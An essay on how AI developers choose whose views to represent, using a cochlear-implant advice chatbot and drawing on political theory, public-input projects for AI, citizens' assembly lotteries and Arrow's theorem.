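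One reply is that people can suffer the same disadvantage without acting together. If the assistant offers only voice calls, it fails everyone who can't hear them, whether or not those people are organised. Young's idea of a series fits such people well. Another reply is that a group may form because somebody represents it. Mansbridge cites the political theorist Lisa Disch, who argues that representatives help create constituencies as well as reflect them. If the developers ask people deafened as adults what they need as a group, some may start to think of themselves as one.

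On Disch's account, a group doesn't have to exist before it is represented. This answers one objection to group representation but raises a problem for developers, who may partly create the group whose opinion they then report. They can at least describe their sources in terms that readers can check, such as "Seven of the ten signers on our panel, whom we found through two associations, preferred answer X." Chasalow and Levy similarly conclude that the word "representative" should rarely be used without explanation, because it may mean typical, proportionate or merely inclusive, and because it lends authority to whoever uses it. George Gallup, for example, advertised his early opinion polls as the voice of the common man. The polls also served businesses and the press, and they undersampled African Americans, immigrants, women and people on low incomes, partly because these people didn't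 match the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

### Hardening identities

Nancy Fraser objects to the benefit premise. In *Rethinking Recognition* (2000), she warned that a politics built on recognising group identities tends to "reify" them, or treat them as fixed when people keep changing them. Members then come under pressure to conform to the group's official culture, and those who experiment or dissent look disloyal. This also hides the struggle within the group over who may define it. The benefits go to the members who best fit the official description.

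The developers could easily cause this. If they reserve seats for people who "represent Deaf culture", they will tend to choose signers from Deaf families who have no implant. A signer who decides to get an implant might then fear losing their seat. Outsiders can also impose an ideal. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, for which the researchers wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. They chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left Black residents out of their results. They had let their existing idea of a typical American determine whom they counted as representative.

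Fraser proposed asking whether rules and customs prevent some people from taking part as equals, and then changing those rules. The remedy is sometimes to acknowledge a group difference and sometimes to stop treating it as important. The panel could pay for interpreters, accept comments in signed video and hold meetings when working people can attend. None of these measures requires anyone to prove they are culturally Deaf.

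Mansbridge's answer is to make group representation temporary and easy to change. She justifies it by a history of exclusion, so the justification lapses once the barriers are gone. She ranks the methods by how hard they are to change. Constitutional quotas are the most rigid, followed by quotas in law, then quotas that parties adopt for their own candidates. The most flexible measures help people compete for ordinary places, for example through training, childcare or campaign money. Building group weights into a trained model is close to setting a constitutional quota, while panel seats reviewed each year are more like a party's quota.

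She has since become more favourable to some quotas outside the United States. In 2023 she cited work by Ana Catalano Weeks, who found that legal gender quotas for parties can come to seem natural, give women more power in the legislature and have their greatest effect on issues such as parental leave, which party leaders might otherwise avoid. Fraser's worry still applies, because people have stopped questioning a quota once it seems natural. But there is evidence that quotas have benefits, and anyone who prefers flexible measures should weigh the benefits they might lose.

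For the implant assistant, time-limited categories are a reasonable compromise. Each category could expire after two years unless the developers consult the people in it and show that it still serves a purpose. The developers could also store separate answers about language, devices and age at deafness instead of a single label, so that they can group people differently later.

Old data can also make a group's traits seem permanent. Chasalow and Levy describe American life insurers in the 1880s, who paid Black customers only two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium. The insurers cited higher death rates in the 1870 census and argued that the difference would always exist. Activists replied that figures from so soon after slavery couldn't represent a future in freedom, and that equality was a right regardless of the figures. They won anti-discrimination laws in several northern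 states. Signers' preferences today likewise reflect today's devices and schools, and a model trained on them will keep treating them as current.

A company could use an expiry date on a group's representation to drop the group once it becomes inconvenient. Some claims to representation shouldn't expire at all. Mansbridge agrees with Lara Greaves and Jennifer Curtin that when a treaty gives an Indigenous people its own representatives, the treaty should prevail, and her conditions hardly matter.

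### Who speaks for the group

Even if a group exists and representation would help it, its representatives may not speak for the other members. Studies of American legislators offer evidence for this objection. In the 1970s, New Hampshire had more women in its legislature than any other state, but Irene Diamond found that most of them didn't see themselves as acting for women. Many were older homemakers, and the job paid $200 a year and attracted little competition. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of Congress, concluded that electing more of them wouldn't necessarily do more for Black people's tangible interests.

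Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and others may accept or reject. An election is only one way to support such a claim. Each claim describes the people represented and always leaves something out. If the developers tell parents and journalists that their panel speaks for signing Deaf people, and that these people want sign language in every answer, they are making such a claim, and the signers may not recognise themselves in it. On Saward's account, a claim's legitimacy depends mainly on whether the people supposedly represented accept it when they could refuse.

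Acceptance can be a poor test. A Black member of Congress told Swain that his constituents' loyalty to their incumbents was "shameless" and meant that nobody checked on his performance. Mansbridge expects this danger to shrink when several members of the group compete to represent it, because people can then compare them. People who have never heard of the assistant can't object to it, so their silence shouldn't count as consent.

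Suzanne Dovi argued in 2002 that membership of a group isn't enough to qualify someone to represent it, and that representatives should preferably have strong mutual relationships with its worst-off members. Those members must also recognise the representative as someone who shares their aims. For the panel, this favours a signer whom isolated deaf people, deafblind people or signers with implants already turn to over one who is merely well known. Developers will find such relationships hard to verify from outside, but they can ask each candidate who their contacts are and then check with those people.

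Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's *Elite Capture* (2022) criticises well-meaning people for deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. Education, money and connections have usually helped that person get there, while the people with the most urgent problems are absent. Deference also lets everyone else avoid responsibility for a difficult question by handing it over and treating any answer as authoritative. Táíwò would rather have people work together to change conditions for those who are absent. A defender of descriptive representation can accept all this and still say that one unrepresentative member is better than none. But developers who have filled their seats should then ask who couldn't take part, and whether the answers work for those people.

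Choosing speakers for their skill can conflict with choosing them for their resemblance to the group. Chasalow and Levy illustrate this with American crop statistics. From the 1860s, the Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers to estimate the harvest in their districts. It valued them for their unusually good judgment, so they were deliberately unlike other farmers. In the 1920s the estimates proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours had misled the volunteers. The department then asked farmers to report only on their own farms, so it needed typical farmers, and it eventually drew random samples. The figures improved, but the department lost its long relationships with farmers, who no longer had the same part in the process.

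An AI developer faces a similar choice between a random sample of signers and a few experienced advocates. The sample is better for finding out what signers prefer, but advocates may be better at spotting breaches of people's rights. Chasalow and Levy note that lawyers who work with a group don't have to belong to it. But they also cite Sasha Costanza-Chock, who warns that designers who use stand-ins for a community build in false assumptions about what its members want. The implant assistant's developer could have a sample of signers rate its answers and a panel that includes advocates examine them.

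Critics of participatory AI argue that representation does not guarantee influence. Mona Sloane and colleagues describe "participation-washing", in which a company gains legitimacy from people's involvement while treating them as tokens or extracting free work from them. Chasalow and Levy add that debating who is on the panel may distract people from asking whether the system should be deployed at all. Signers might reasonably think that no chatbot should advise parents about cochlear implants, but they cannot express that view through a panel that can only edit the chatbot's answers.

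Members therefore need a way to reject a claim made in their name. Before the developers attribute a view to signers, they could publish it in writing and in signed video, and invite objections from anyone who identifies as a signer. If people object, the developers would withdraw the attribution or report the disagreement alongside it. Self-identification is adequate here, because falsely claiming to be a signer brings no vote on X and Y. An organised campaign could still try to discredit an accurate statement, so the developers should consider the reasons for the objections as well as their number.

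### The claims of individuals

Liberal critics deny that groups are entitled to representation. Brian Barry argued in *Culture and Equality* (2001) that justice requires equal rights and opportunities for individual citizens, and that policies for cultural groups are often based on a misdescription of the problem. If deaf children leave school with a poor education, each child has a complaint about schooling, and appointing a representative for Deaf culture doesn't resolve it. Chandran Kukathas, in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), pointed out that groups constantly change, partly in response to the law, and that leaders and ordinary members often want different things. A group right may therefore strengthen the leaders. He would protect people's freedom to form and leave associations.

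Defenders of group representation can concede that only individuals ultimately have claims. An individual signer can complain that a panel of hearing people is likely to misunderstand her situation, and including some signers would address her complaint. The group then matters as a means of meeting individuals' claims. Mansbridge's argument takes this form when she defends descriptive representation as a social good, worth having if its disadvantages aren't too great, without claiming that groups have a right to it.

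This reply gives little support to Young's group veto, which Mansbridge also doubts, because vetoes favour the status quo and somebody would have to decide which groups deserve one. In the implant case, a veto for signers could block an answer that many deaf implant users want. But Kukathas's remedy is also weak here, because signers are free to stop using the assistant, but doing so doesn't change what it tells hearing parents.

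The liberal objection is a useful test for developers. Whenever they give a group a place or a weight, they should be able to name the individuals who would otherwise suffer and explain how. They should also let people decline to count as members. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop titled "Please Don't Include Us" and observe that collecting more data about a group can expose it to surveillance, especially if its members cannot easily refuse.

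### Models as delegates and trustees

Someone who thinks that only individuals have claims might want to represent each person separately. Language models seem to make this possible, because a model could learn a person's opinions and then judge thousands of draft answers in their place. Lazar and Manuali (2025) examine several projects of this kind in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* and advise against using language models to make formal democratic decisions.

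Lazar and Manuali don't think models can yet predict a person's judgments reliably. Their other objections would apply even to a perfect predictor. The model works from opinions the person gave earlier, so it treats them as fixed. Repeated questioning could solve this, but people also change their minds by talking with people who disagree with them, and Lazar and Manuali think seeing a matter from another person's side is valuable in itself. A signer and a hearing father who talk about his daughter may each change their view, while their two models would only record that they disagree. Lazar and Manuali also object that the person loses the chance to take part.

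Lazar and Manuali also argue that people who lose a decision need a reason to accept it. After a majority vote, they can see how many people were on each side. If a language model combines everyone's views into a statement, the losers can't inspect how it did so or rule out bias and tampering. Lazar and Manuali want a procedure for settling conflicts to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and they doubt that language models will ever meet these conditions. They admit that much less is at stake in setting rules for a chatbot than in using the power of the state, and they see little harm in experiments with chatbot design. The stakes of advice that affects a child's hearing and language lie between the two.

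A model that represents someone could act as a delegate, who does what the people represented want, or as a trustee, who does what seems best for them. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would act in the second way. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and a smaller version of each. The researchers had GPT-4o invent biographies of 100 American voters. In the delegate condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the voter in the short and long term, and a formula turned these estimates into a vote.

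A simple version of the formula is U = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value, where α is the weight on the short term. Suppose a model acting as trustee for a family gives answer Y (referral first) a short-term value of 70 and a long-term value of 50, and gives answer X (equal space) 60 and 65. Y then wins only if the short term gets more than 60 per cent of the weight. The developers can see and adjust the weight, but the model supplies the four values, and its own opinion about life with or without sign language can affect them.

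Fulay and colleagues found that this does happen. They first asked each model for its own view of every policy, without asking it to represent a voter. On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that emphasised the long term usually voted closer to the model's own view than delegates did. For GPT-4o, agreement with that view rose from 63 per cent of votes as a delegate to 83 per cent as a trustee. Averaged across the four models, the size of the change depended on the voter.

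| Voters | Votes matching the model's own view, as delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustees did better on questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. When voting on behalf of Republican profiles, delegates matched the expert position 68 per cent of the time and trustees 87 per cent. But the models' own views matched the experts' on all these questions, so the trustees may again have been moving towards the model's views. The voters were also fictional, so nobody knows whether the delegates would predict real people's votes or the trustees would serve real people's interests. The models tested are older than those available in autumn 2026.

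Parents' questions about cochlear implants are partly about what deaf children need and partly about values. Parents would benefit from hearing that deaf children need a full language early, even if they first want reassurance. But whether a Deaf life is a good life is contested, and a model acting as a trustee would probably replace a signer's opinion with its own, especially if the two views were far apart. If developers use models as representatives at all, it is safer to make the model a delegate whose votes the person can see and correct.

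Mansbridge considers the choice between delegate and trustee almost obsolete for human politicians. It made sense when representatives travelled to a distant capital by carriage, but today they can stay in touch with the people they represent. She prefers "recursive representation", in which the two sides keep responding to each other. An AI developer could do the same by taking a draft back to signers, revising it and returning again. This costs more than running a model, but the developer doesn't have to guess what the signers would have said.

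### When descriptive representation is worth its costs

Mansbridge answers the question in her title with "a contingent yes", because the benefits depend on a group's circumstances. She names four circumstances in which the benefits are greatest. The table shows how these apply to two of the groups in the implant example. Its entries are judgments that the developers would have to check.

| Circumstance | Signing Deaf people | Hearing parents |
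|---|---|---|
| Mistrust hinders communication | Likely, given the history of deaf schooling | Less likely |
| Interests are not yet articulated | Yes, as new treatments appear | Yes, soon after a diagnosis |
| Others have treated the group as unfit to decide | Yes | No |
| Members doubt that the body is legitimate | Likely if hearing people run it | Unlikely |

Members of a group improve the discussion when there is mistrust or when the group's interests are unarticulated. The other two circumstances concern wider effects. When people see members of a group in positions of authority, they stop assuming that members of that group can't hold such positions. Mansbridge cares more about changing the minds of the powerful than about providing role models.

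Mansbridge weighs these benefits against several costs. Critics exaggerate one of them when they say that representatives chosen because they resemble their group will be less able. This could be true of an assembly drawn by lot, but it is much less of a problem when an institution adds a group to its usual selection, because it can still pick capable members. Mansbridge (2015), in *Should Workers Represent Workers?*, identifies a more serious cost, which is that people start to judge politicians by their background instead of their ability and willingness to promote good policies. Separate representation can also weaken people's ties to the wider community, though in some institutions it brings them into that community.

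Mansbridge suggests deciding which groups should get reserved places by asking whether a group has fewer representatives than chance would produce, whether its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and whether dominant groups have ever made it hard or illegal for them to do so. Signing Deaf people would probably meet all three conditions. People deafened late in life may also be missing from the panel, but they have no comparable history of exclusion, so better recruitment and live captions could be enough. Hearing parents are unlikely to be missing, because they are the assistant's main users.

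Descriptive representation has limits even where it is justified. Mansbridge accepts Katherine Tate's finding that Black Americans feel better represented by Black politicians but don't come to trust the political system more. Developers who set up a panel of signers to win Deaf people's trust in their company may not succeed, even if the assistant's answers improve.

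## How public-input projects for AI have chosen participants

Several AI developers have asked members of the public how their systems should behave. To choose participants, they usually defined a population, such as the adults of one country, and recruited a sample that matched it on a few characteristics. None of them balanced a sample by hearing or use of sign language, so the projects also show what happens to a small group when nobody deliberately recruits its members.

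### An early case: rules from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to let Americans write a constitution for a chatbot. A constitution is a list of principles that a model learns to follow during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes each step and the choices it required.

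They defined the public as adults in the United States. A survey company found a group of 1,002 people that matched that population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers did not match the group by race because they depended on the company's demographic tools. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without this filter produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42 per cent had not, and a chatbot can affect people who have never heard of one, as the deaf child in the implant example shows.

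Participants used Polis, the platform that groups people by how they vote, to vote on short statements about the chatbot's behaviour. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants submitted another 1,127. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything a constitution could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. The average participant cast about 38 votes, enough to cover about a seventh of them.

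Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups, A and B. The researchers ranked the statements by Polis's consensus score, which is the product of the two groups' agreement rates. The lowest score among the statements they included was 0.723. Neither rate can exceed 100 per cent, so a statement needed the agreement of at least 72 per cent of each group, and either group, whatever its size, could block it. A statement with 90 per cent agreement in one group and 80 per cent in the other would score 0.72 and just miss.

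The groups had no other role and received no names or seats. The researchers also did not compare votes across demographic groups. Huang and colleagues explain that such comparisons carried privacy risks and that they didn't want to claim to speak for particular demographics. This avoided some of the dangers of group representation, but the researchers could not tell whether, for example, people on low incomes disliked the result.

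Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public to keep the two documents comparable. If Anthropic's list had been shorter, the public's ideas would have needed more agreement to be included. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

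Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. It matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion.

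One public principle favours answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. According to the 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution. A general sample can therefore help a minority that has very few members in it. If one adult in 1,000 is a Deaf signer, a sample of 1,002 includes about one. But some people who regard Deafness as a culture reject the word "disability", and that one participant would have little chance of changing the wording.

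### When the company writes the options

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The relevant public was in principle the whole world, but participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI describes the pool as covering a wide range of ages, genders, races, education levels and experience with AI, which is a looser standard than matching each characteristic to its share of a population.

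OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants ranked four answers to each, explained their choices, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec or propose rules for it. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

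OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, which may have raised its 80 per cent agreement with people. An average can also hide much lower agreement in a small group. If 5 per cent of participants agreed with the model only half the time and everyone else agreed 82 per cent of the time, the overall figure would still be about 80 per cent.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to its Model Spec. In one, a language model proposed edits and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed edits after reading the responses, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks such as mass manipulation. They adopted some, which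 were due to appear in the next release, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to participants, and it lists this among the project's limitations.

In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog, released two versions of the criteria that these participants had written and rated. The full version has about 15 criteria per prompt, some of which conflict. The core version keeps at most four per prompt that had high average ratings and were compatible with one another. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the model should include relevant Islamic context, and under another it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it. Neither is in the core version. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often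 reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

The full version's scoring also favours criteria that many people rated. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so every new criterion had exactly one rater. If a signer wrote that an answer about implants should mention sign language, other people who agreed could not add their support.

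Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores ordered about 75 per cent of pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking. The core version, which cut the list to four criteria, was almost as accurate as the full version at predicting the crowd's ranking, but the test did not measure how the cut affected the people whose criteria were removed.

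As with approval methods, the options on offer limit what even a well-chosen sample reveals. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each national sample by age, gender, education and region, and the American one also by race. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had picked three of the answers to differ in values, such as religious tradition against secular reason. People's choices varied widely in every country. All 21 language models tested on the same prompts in English leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and their answers fitted only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

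On average, only 15 per cent of the sets of four answers from these models included at least one that leaned towards traditional values. The share rose to 60 per cent when the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values.

Zhang and colleagues then used this technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A data-labelling platform recruited the participants. The researchers also marked out subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total. Developers who train on the full dataset will therefore draw on a different mix of people from those who use only these subsets. The dataset keeps each person's choices separate and applies no voting rule, so developers have to decide how to combine them.

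### Agents in place of people

Most people won't spend the time it would take to ask them about every decision. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether AI agents could represent them. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. Of the 814 people who finished, 68 failed an attention check, which left 746.

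Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In the first, direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing invented people. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in such a debate. In the third, a single model wrote the budget alone, drawing on an interview with the participant and on interviews with invented people. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 when an agent took the participant's place and 6.1 when a single model wrote the budget.

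Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent figure matches the effects on a satisfaction questionnaire (0.26 out of 0.38), but when participants compared the three processes directly, agents closed 58 per cent of the gap (0.33 out of 0.57).

The study also offers evidence on Lazar and Manuali's objection that people lose the chance to change their minds when a model represents them. Participants still shifted their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 when they spoke for themselves. But the other speakers were all AI agents, so the experiment can't show what happens when agents represent a real public whose members disagree.

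People can have unequal influence even when each has an agent. In 5,947 discussions among agents for invented people, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, was less cooperative, asked for specific figures or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence, and those running on Mistral Large had the least. A signer who told her agent to be brief and polite could have less influence than a hearing parent with a pushier agent. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested this.

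### Drawing a panel by lot

Citizens' assemblies use a more demanding selection method. Organisers typically invite randomly chosen households, and those willing to serve form a pool. The organisers then set quotas, such as equal numbers of women and men, and draw a panel that meets them. In *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (2021), Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz and colleagues showed how to make each volunteer's chance of selection as equal as the quotas allow. Their algorithm looks for panels that satisfy every quota and gives each panel a probability, so that the lowest individual chance is as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. The organisers then draw one panel using these probabilities.

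Suppose 20 people volunteer for a panel of four, which must have two women and two men, and two people under 50 and two older. The volunteers are one younger woman, nine older women, nine younger men and one older man. Two older women and two younger men would meet the quotas, but if the organisers always chose such a panel, the younger woman and the older man would have no chance of being chosen. If one draw in five includes both of them, with one older woman and one younger man, all 20 volunteers have a 20 per cent chance.

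Under some quotas, no lottery can give every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If 16 women and four men volunteer, and the quota reserves two places for each sex, a woman has a 12.5 per cent chance and a man has a 50 per cent chance.

Whoever chooses the quota features decides which groups a panel must represent. In the first example, women always get half the places, and so do people under 50, yet four panels in five include no woman under 50. A quota for younger women would fix this, but only if the organisers thought of that combination. Suppose one of the 20 volunteers is a Deaf signer. Without a quota for signers, she has a 20 per cent chance of a place, so most panels have no signer. With a quota of one, she is certain of a place and the other 19 volunteers share the remaining three. The algorithm works equally well with or without this quota, so the organisers need some other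 reason to include it or leave it out. They also need a rule for who counts as a signer, in case a volunteer who has a cochlear implant and signs only a little claims the place.

The AI projects that used quotas had no comparable lottery across the whole population. Survey companies and Prolific recruit from people who have already signed up, so anyone who never joins such a panel cannot be selected. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own sample. Assemblies have a milder version of this problem, because many people ignore the invitation.

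### Testing whether the input had any effect

A well-drawn panel achieves little if the system ignores it. In May 2026, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, proposed treating an AI system as a social choice function, an aggregation rule that selects a single option. They write it as:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the user's prompt, P₁ to Pₙ are the preferences stated by n stakeholders, and Y is the system's answer. For a given prompt, the stakeholders are the voters and the possible answers are the candidates. If a parent asks about implants, the preferences might include a signer's request to cover sign language and a surgeon's request to mention the risks of delay.

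This makes it possible to apply conditions from voting theory to a finished system, but some of them are easy to satisfy for the wrong reason. Anonymity requires the system to treat everyone's preferences equally, and Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can do this by ignoring everybody. They consider the participation condition, which requires that nobody gets a worse answer by stating their preferences than by staying silent, a first step towards something better. But a system that ignores everybody also satisfies this condition, because stating a preference doesn't change its answer.

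Their more useful proposal is to compare the system's answers with and without stakeholder input. The consultation has made things worse if everyone prefers the answer without input or, on a stricter standard, if a majority does. If the two are indistinguishable, the consultation has probably had no effect. A language model's answers vary by chance, so one pair proves little. The implant assistant's developers could generate 200 answers with the panel's preferences and 200 without. If 120 of the first set and 118 of the second gave sign language equal space, they would have no evidence that the panel had changed anything on that point. Counts of 120 and 60 would be evidence that it had.

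The developers could extend this test by removing only the signers' preferences. If the answers stayed the same, the signers had no detectable influence, even if the panel as a whole did. The developers would need to know which preferences came from signers.

Collective Constitutional AI came closest to such a test, because Anthropic trained its two models identically apart from the constitution. However, it compared the public's principles with Anthropic's own and did not include a model trained without any. OpenAI's 80 per cent agreement measures how far participants' judgements of answers matched the company's existing rules, so the figure would have been just as high if OpenAI had then discarded their responses.

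Bachmann and colleagues present a framework rather than an experiment, and they note that measuring participation would require new benchmarks. They take the list of stakeholders as given. They suggest that a deliberative council could decide how much weight each group's preferences get, but someone would have to choose the council's members, which raises the boundary problem again.

### Who could dispute the categories, and who decided

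None of these projects reports letting participants dispute the categories researchers used to select or balance them. Participants could give other kinds of input, and the projects differed in who made the final decisions.

| Project | What participants could contribute | Who had the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Votes and new statements about the chatbot | The researchers, who moderated, merged and selected statements, and Anthropic, which decided what to use in Claude |
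| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings, reasons and criteria | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Community Alignment | Choices, explanations and some of the prompts | Whoever trains a model on the data |
| AI agents standing in for people | Interviews and, in one process, arguments | Nobody, because the budgets were an exercise |

In the two projects aimed at a company's own rules, the company made the final decision. OpenAI reasonably argues that people who judge one answer at a time can't see some risks, such as the effect of a political campaign sending millions of tailored messages. This justifies having experts review the public's proposals, but it doesn't explain why participants couldn't see the outcome and object before it became final.

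Letting people dispute the categories would be easier than letting them make the final decision. Before recruiting, the implant assistant's developers could publish their planned quotas and ask Deaf organisations, implant users and parents what was missing. If several people replied that age at deafness mattered more than region, the developers could change the quotas or explain why they had not. The developers would still choose whom to ask first, but people they did not ask could at least see which groups they had considered.

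## Deciding between groups that share no standard

Suppose the developers of the implant assistant have settled every dispute about membership and measured what each group prefers. Most signing Deaf people favour answer X, which gives sign language and implants equal space, because they judge it by whether a child gains a language and a community. Most hearing parents favour answer Y, which leads with referral for an implant, because they judge it by how well a child will hear and speak. The developers still have to choose an answer, though neither group accepts the other's standard.

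One can argue from four premises that they cannot choose neutrally:

1. The groups judge the answers by different standards.
2. Every way of weighing the groups' preferences against each other relies on some standard.
3. The groups also disagree about any standard the developers could use to set the weights.
4. A decision is neutral only if it relies on no standard that one of the groups disputes.

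The second premise covers methods that don't seem to involve weights. A headcount treats each person's preference as equally important, however much that person stands to lose. A coin toss treats X and Y as deserving the same chance. Even refusing to answer leaves parents with whatever their clinic tells them.

The third premise is easier to doubt. People who disagree about abortion often accept the same election result, so groups can disagree about an answer and still agree on how to decide. In the implant case, they probably disagree about how to decide too. Signers have reason to object to a headcount that hearing people will always win, and parents have reason to object to weights that give strangers more say than parents over advice about their own children. But this is a guess about what the groups would say, which developers could check by asking them.

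The fourth premise sets a strict test for neutrality, and a decision can fail it and still be reasonable. A thief's objection to the law against theft, for example, doesn't make that law unfair. So even if all four premises are true, which would mean the developers can't decide without taking a side somewhere, some decisions may still be much better than others.

### Arrow's theorem

Voting theory gives a precise account of how far a procedure can go using only people's rankings. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn each person's ranking of the options into one ranking for the whole society. Conitzer and colleagues list the conditions he set:

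- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- Consistency: society's ranking covers every pair of options, and if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
- Unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one fixed person's preference between any two options always prevails.

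Majority voting fails the consistency condition. Suppose the developers bring back answer Z, which leaves out implants. A mother ranks the answers X, Y, Z. A father who wants a clear recommendation, whichever it is, ranks them Y, Z, X. A signer ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The proof uses the same pattern of preferences. A group is decisive if society adopts every preference that all its members share. The whole population is decisive by unanimity. Suppose we split a decisive group into two parts. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so society does too. If society also ranks A above C, the first part has prevailed on that pair against everyone else. If it doesn't, it must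 rank B above A to be consistent, and the second part has prevailed against everyone else. By independence, that part would prevail on the same pair whatever people thought of the third option. A further step extends its power to every pair, so one of the two parts is decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a decisive group of one person.

Designers have to give up at least one condition. Conitzer and colleagues observe that designers generally need to weaken independence if they want to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes. Borda count weakens independence, so adding an option that nobody ranks first can change the winner. Designers could instead restrict the domain. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the options can be arranged on a line so that each person's support falls steadily on either side of their favourite. The three answers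 can be ordered Y, X, Z by how much space they give sign language. The mother's and the signer's rankings meet Black's condition on this line, but the father's doesn't, because he ranks the middle answer last.

People can agree that such a line is what matters and still want opposite ends of it. Groups that judge by different standards may not even agree on the line, so cycles are a greater risk for them. But Arrow's theorem doesn't prove the third premise, because it also applies to friends choosing a restaurant, who may happily accept any familiar rule.

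### Comparing welfare between people

Arrow's rules use only rankings. Amartya Sen and others showed in the 1970s that more is possible if a rule can also use information about how well off each person would be. How much more depends on which comparisons between people make sense.

| What people can compare | A rule that meets Arrow's other conditions |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond each person's own ranking | Only dictatorship |
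| The strength of each person's own preferences, on a private scale | Only dictatorship |
| Which of two people is better off | Choose the option that is best for whoever is worst off |
| Which of two people gains more | Choose the option with the largest total welfare |

Scoring answers on private scales doesn't help because nobody knows how to add the scores. Suppose a parent scores answer X at 5 and answer Y at 9, while a signer scores X at 7 and Y at 4. Y has the larger total, by 13 to 12. If the signer had used a scale twice as long, her scores would be 14 and 8, and X would win by 19 to 17, although her opinion of the answers would be the same.

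Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object in *Policy Aggregation* to adding up people's reward functions, which give a number to each action in each situation. Doubling one person's rewards can change the combined result even though the same course of action remains best for that person. A developer who infers rewards from people's behavior therefore can't determine the right scale.

The comparison needs another basis. John Harsanyi suggested imagining oneself living each person's life with that person's tastes. But someone who regards deafness as a loss will probably imagine a signing childhood differently from someone who had one. A list of basic goods would be easier to check. Both sides value a full first language, so both could agree that a child without one is worse off than a child with one, signed or spoken. This allows a partial comparison, which would favour X or Y only if evidence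 showed that one of them left more children without a full first language.

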